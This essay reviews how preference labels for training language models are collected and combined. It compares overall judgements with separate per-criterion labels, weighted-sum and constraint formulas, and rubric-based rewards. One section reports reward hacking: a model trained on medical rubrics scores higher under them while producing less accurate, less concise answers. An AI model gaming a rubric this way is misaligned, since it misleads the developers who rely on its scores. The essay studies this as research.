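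Averaging over many pairs reduces the influence of any one rater, and the reward model can learn a compromise between the raters' priorities. This is the strongest argument for letting raters weigh the criteria freely, but it depends on who the raters are. Five people provided about half of Nakano's data, and at one stage about 20 people provided roughly 80% of Bai's. A compromise among so few people may be quite different from what users in general would choose.

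Letting raters weigh the criteria freely makes most sense when a developer wants to learn what people prefer and has raters who resemble its users. A developer that already knows how it wants a conflict between criteria resolved should write the rule down so that other people can read and criticise it. To find out what a strict rule would discard, the developer could have two groups label the same pairs, one with the rule and one without, using several raters per pair in each group. Researchers could then examine the pairs where the two majorities differ and decide whether the rule gives the better answer.

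## Dividing the criteria among separate judgements and recombining them

A developer can also ask raters to judge each criterion separately, then use a formula to combine the judgements, so that raters don't have to weigh the criteria against each other. A rater might record which response is more accurate and then which is friendlier, without saying which is better overall.

The developer first chooses the criteria and turns each into a question. It then gives every rater all the questions, as Nvidia did in the early HelpSteer releases, or gives each rater only a few, as in the experiment that split six dimensions among three paramedic educators. Next, it trains a reward model for each criterion, or one model that reads the criterion along with the response. Finally, it combines each response's scores into a single reward.

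*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that verdicts on each criterion can be combined into an overall preference, but an overall preference doesn't show which criteria a response met. A developer who later decides that accuracy should count twice as much can recalculate the rewards from separate verdicts, but would need to collect new overall preferences.

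### Rules, error types and safety labels

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web. The rules included bans on threats and financial advice. A rater saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and recorded whether it did. The team also collected overall labels in a separate task, where raters chose the best of several responses.

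The team also tested whether specific rules helped, using 1,078 conversations with a baseline chatbot. In about half, raters tried to make the chatbot break one specific harm rule. In the rest, they tried to make it break a general rule against harmful statements, with the specific rules listed as examples in their instructions. Raters were better at provoking a particular violation when they had only that rule to think about. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which raters with the general rule seemed less likely to think of even though it was on their list. This is good evidence that people can overlook a criterion that a guideline names, although these raters were provoking the chatbot rather than judging it.

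Two raters then judged each conversation on each rule, and no rater judged more than five rules per conversation, to avoid fatigue. Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one. Pooling may explain some of this difference, because the verdict on the specific rules could combine several people's judgements.

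In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues had crowd workers mark where an answer went wrong. Workers highlighted irrelevant or repetitive passages and checked only the rest for factual errors, so no passage counted against an answer twice. They also noted missing information. The team trained a separate reward model for each of the three types of error.

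Pairs of workers agreed on the relevance of 83% of clauses, the factual accuracy of 92% of sentences and the completeness of 85% of answers. They agreed less when they compared whole answers. About three-quarters of answers were incomplete, so chance would produce 62.5% agreement on completeness. Corrected for chance, the 85% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, which is good but less impressive than the raw figure.

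In Wu and colleagues' study, workers took about six minutes per question either to mark up one answer in detail or to compare four answers overall. Detailed feedback therefore took about four times as long per answer, although Wu and colleagues say it costs no more than overall preferences because the time per question was about the same. Workers also had to rewrite the answer they marked, a step a developer could leave out.

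Workers then compared 200 answers from a model trained on detailed feedback with answers from a model trained on overall preferences. They preferred the first model's answer in 30.5% of cases and the second's in 24.5%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The evidence on completeness is stronger, as they judged the first model's answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%.

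*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Crowd workers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

Agreement was 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, but only 61.7% when workers gave a single overall preference on responses from the same round. Researchers who spot-checked the labels approved at least 90% of the separate labels but under 80% of the overall ones. This is the most direct evidence from preference labelling that separating criteria makes labels more consistent. It covers only two criteria, though, and workers may have agreed less on the overall preference because they had different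 priorities. In that case, separating the criteria leaves the developer to settle that disagreement when choosing the formula for recombining them.

### Yes-or-no rubrics applied by models

In the rubric-based rewards of 2025 and 2026, people write or check a list of narrow yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and a language model applies them. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be whether the response tells the user to call an ambulance.

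When each criterion is judged separately, a rater's attention no longer limits the length of the list. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-checked criteria each. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts, or about 26 each. Longer lists still require more requests to the judging model, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*.

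People still improve the criteria. In *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric revised by people was generally stricter than rubrics written by models, which suggests that the revisions mostly fixed overly lenient or vague criteria.

OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, HealthBench, shows how well experts agree on criteria of this kind. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physicians' judgements of whether a response met one of 34 shared criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

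The physicians agreed 77.5% of the time, compared with the 71% typical of expert preferences, but 77% of their verdicts were passes. Two physicians who each passed 77% of responses at random would agree 65% of the time, so the kappa is only about 0.37. Lv's experts reached a kappa of 0.428 with a single overall choice. The tasks are too different to show that overall choices are more reliable, but the physicians' low kappa shows that a narrow yes-or-no question doesn't guarantee agreement.

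The choice of criterion explained at most 7% of the variation in disagreement. Missing information mattered more, with physicians disagreeing in 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. A developer might therefore gain more by removing ambiguous prompts than by rewording criteria. However, no physician judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual physicians being inconsistent.

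Models may be able to apply rubrics about as well as people do. Mahmoud and colleagues report that three leading models' agreement with expert graders fell within the range of the experts' agreement with one another. That isn't a high standard if the kappa among experts is below 0.4.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Most rubric-based rewards use a weighted sum:

reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. Some versions also subtract points for faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the formula's main weakness as compensation, where a response can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones.

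A threshold prevents this by rejecting any response whose harm is above a limit and using the helpfulness score as the reward for the rest. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a weighted sum with a similar rule, under which a response that makes a listed mistake loses the credit it earned elsewhere.

Safe RLHF uses a constraint on the average response. With R for helpfulness and C for harm, where C above 0 means unsafe, the goal is:

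maximise the average of R, subject to the average of C being at most 0

Training rewards each response with R − kC, where k is the weight on harm. Throughout training, k rises when the model's responses are too harmful on average and falls when they are safer than required.

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain. Response A gives thorough instructions for using a strong chemical but doesn't say to open a window. Response B recommends a plunger or a plumber. A scores 9 for helpfulness and 1 for harm, and B scores 5 for helpfulness and −2 for harm.

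| Formula | A | B | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, k fixed at 1 | 8 | 7 | A |
| Threshold, harm at most 0 | Rejected | 5 | B |
| Constraint, model too harmful so far, k = 2 | 7 | 9 | B |
| Constraint, model safer than required, k = 0.5 | 8.5 | 6 | A |

The constraint applies to an average, so the preferred response to one user depends on how the model answers others, and very safe responses can offset a few dangerous ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later versions with stricter requirements, including one that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee of safety.

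Dai and colleagues compared their method, which adjusts the weight, with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and when GPT-4 judged the results, even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the changing weight. In principle, fixing the weight at the value where the adjustment settles should lead to a similar model, so much of the benefit may come from not having to guess that value.

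Small differences between formulas can matter when there are many criteria. Sparrow's developers averaged its rule scores in two ways. Suppose a response has a 1% chance of having followed one particular rule out of 23, and certainly followed the rest. The ordinary average, which they used in training, is 0.96. The geometric average, which they used to choose among finished responses, is 0.82. Under either average, one serious violation doesn't disqualify a response, and it would lower the score even less if there were more rules.

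### Combining scores by formula or in the head

Research on hiring and university admissions gives the strongest reason to let a formula combine the judgements. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes argued that even an equally weighted sum often predicts outcomes better than experts do. A 2013 meta-analysis of hiring and admissions decisions by Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found that formulas predicted job performance over 50% better than experts who combined the information in their heads, even when the experts knew the job and the organisation well.

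One likely reason is that a formula weights each quality the same way every time, while people have trouble doing so even when they know the rule. Preference raters probably have the same trouble. But researchers can check a prediction about an applicant against later grades or job performance, and a preference label has no such outcome to check against. Kuncel's result therefore supports using a formula to apply weights consistently, but it doesn't show which weights are right.

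Dawes's success with equal weights also may not carry over to preference labelling. When good qualities tend to occur together, almost any positive weights produce a similar ranking of applicants, but the choice of weights matters much more when criteria conflict.

When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 and left the other two weights unchanged, answers became about a third shorter, and the share of sentences that their reward model classified as free of factual errors fell from 86% to 76%. A formula makes the choice between these results explicit, but someone still has to make it.

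### What noisy labels cost

Whether separate labels are worth collecting depends on how much more accurate they are and how long they take. Suppose a rater gives the wrong label at random with probability e. Each wrong label cancels a right one, so the average effect measured from the labels is only 1 − 2e times the true effect. To estimate a small effect as precisely as with error-free labels, the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

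| Probability of a wrong label, e | Share of the signal left | Labels needed for each error-free label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 60% | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 4 |
| 0.35 | 30% | 11 |

Halving the remaining signal quadruples the number of labels needed, so a modest improvement in accuracy can save a lot of labelling when raters are close to guessing.

If two raters make independent errors at the same rate e and there are no ties, (1 − 2e)² equals twice their agreement rate minus 1, so agreement can be used to estimate it. By this measure, 1,000 overall labels from Dai's workers are worth about 233 error-free ones, while 1,000 helpfulness labels are worth about 380 and 1,000 safety labels about 331.

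If a budget pays for 1,000 overall labels and each separate question takes as long as an overall choice, the same budget covers only 500 labels of each kind, worth 190 for helpfulness and 165 for safety. The overall labels are more precise in that case. But if one worker can answer both questions in 10% more time than an overall choice takes, the budget covers 909 of each, worth about 345 and 301, and the separate labels are more precise. In Quan's small experiment, scoring five criteria slowed raters by about 10%. Dai's workers also had to check 14 categories of harm, which probably took longer.

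The same reasoning works for more criteria. If e falls from 0.35 for an overall label to 0.20 for a narrow one, each narrow label is worth four overall labels. With five criteria, one rater who answers all five questions in twice the time of an overall choice gives a more precise result on every criterion. If five raters instead each read both responses to answer one question, the labels take five times as long in total and are worth only four times as much. Dividing the criteria among raters therefore makes most sense when the material is quick to read, when each question needs a different specialist, or when a single rater would skip some questions.

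Precise labels on each criterion can still give an unreliable verdict when the criteria conflict. If each of five equally important criteria is labelled with an error rate of e = 0.20 and one response is better on only three, choosing the response that wins more labels identifies the better one 65% of the time. A single overall label with e = 0.35 is equally accurate. Separate labels have the least advantage on the pairs that raters find hardest to judge overall.

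All these figures assume that errors are random and independent. If raters overlook the same thing, more labels can make the result worse. Suppose a response states a false claim so confidently that 60% of raters miss it and choose the wrong response. A single label is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three raters 65%, a majority of 15 raters 79%, and a majority of 101 raters about 98%. The developer would see a clear majority and have no reason to doubt it.

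A separate question about facts prevents this only if it leads raters to find the false claim. Hosking's raters missed factual errors in confidently written texts even when the form included a question about them.

### Where adding up criteria goes wrong

In a weighted sum, a given score on one criterion adds the same amount to the total whatever the other scores are, but its real value often depends on them. For example, clear, detailed instructions are valuable when they're correct, but if they give the wrong dose of a medicine, the detail makes them more dangerous, and a weighted sum would still add points for it.

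*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes an alternative in which a group of criteria earns credit only if the response meets all of them. This suits criteria that are useless on their own, such as the right drug and the right dose. But it makes judging errors more harmful. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good responses on each criterion, and these errors are independent, a perfect response passes a group of five only 77% of the time.

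Adding correlated scores can count one impression several times. If a fluent style raises a rater's scores for clarity, accuracy and completeness, the formula rewards fluency three times. Averaging also reduces error less when the errors in the scores are correlated. If the errors in five scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, averaging the five reduces error only as much as averaging 1.7 independent scores would.

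Yazdani and colleagues treat the criteria as evidence of a single underlying quality, much as a test designer treats exam questions, and estimate that quality from the pattern of verdicts. Their method scored 1.7 points higher than a standard one across four sets of tasks. It suits criteria that all measure the same thing, but not criteria that can conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Such models also usually assume that the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, so they don't remove a halo effect.

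The most serious problem is that a response can satisfy every item and still be bad. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics and had other leading models compare its answers with those from before training. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges rating overall quality without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The judges without the rubric rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

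The rubrics are a plausible cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to avoiding faults or checking that claims were true. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way an answer could mislead. The judges were models, so people might not have preferred the original answers by the same margin.

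Rubrics don't always make answers longer. In *Autorubric*, training on expert-checked criteria raised the average score on 81 held-out prompts from 0.756 to 0.795 and made responses a third shorter. Style and format improved most, while some problems with content and facts remained. Under any rubric, responses may improve first on the criteria that are easy to meet, so the total score can rise without progress on the harder ones.

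Raters can see some faults only by comparing many responses. Glaese and colleagues point out that a chatbot could obey a rule against stereotypes in every conversation and yet rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists. In their tests, training made Sparrow break fewer rules but worsened some biases of this kind. Judging each response on more criteria would not have revealed these biases.

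Developers can find some of the missing criteria by collecting a small number of overall labels alongside the separate ones. When raters given only the general harm rule tried to provoke the baseline chatbot, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that none of the specific rules covered. If raters repeatedly prefer a response that the formula scores lower, developers can read those pairs for a quality that the criteria leave out. Sometimes the disagreement will come from rater error instead. Glaese and colleagues suspected that some raters choosing the best response picked ones that broke the rules, because many of these raters had never done the rule-judging task.
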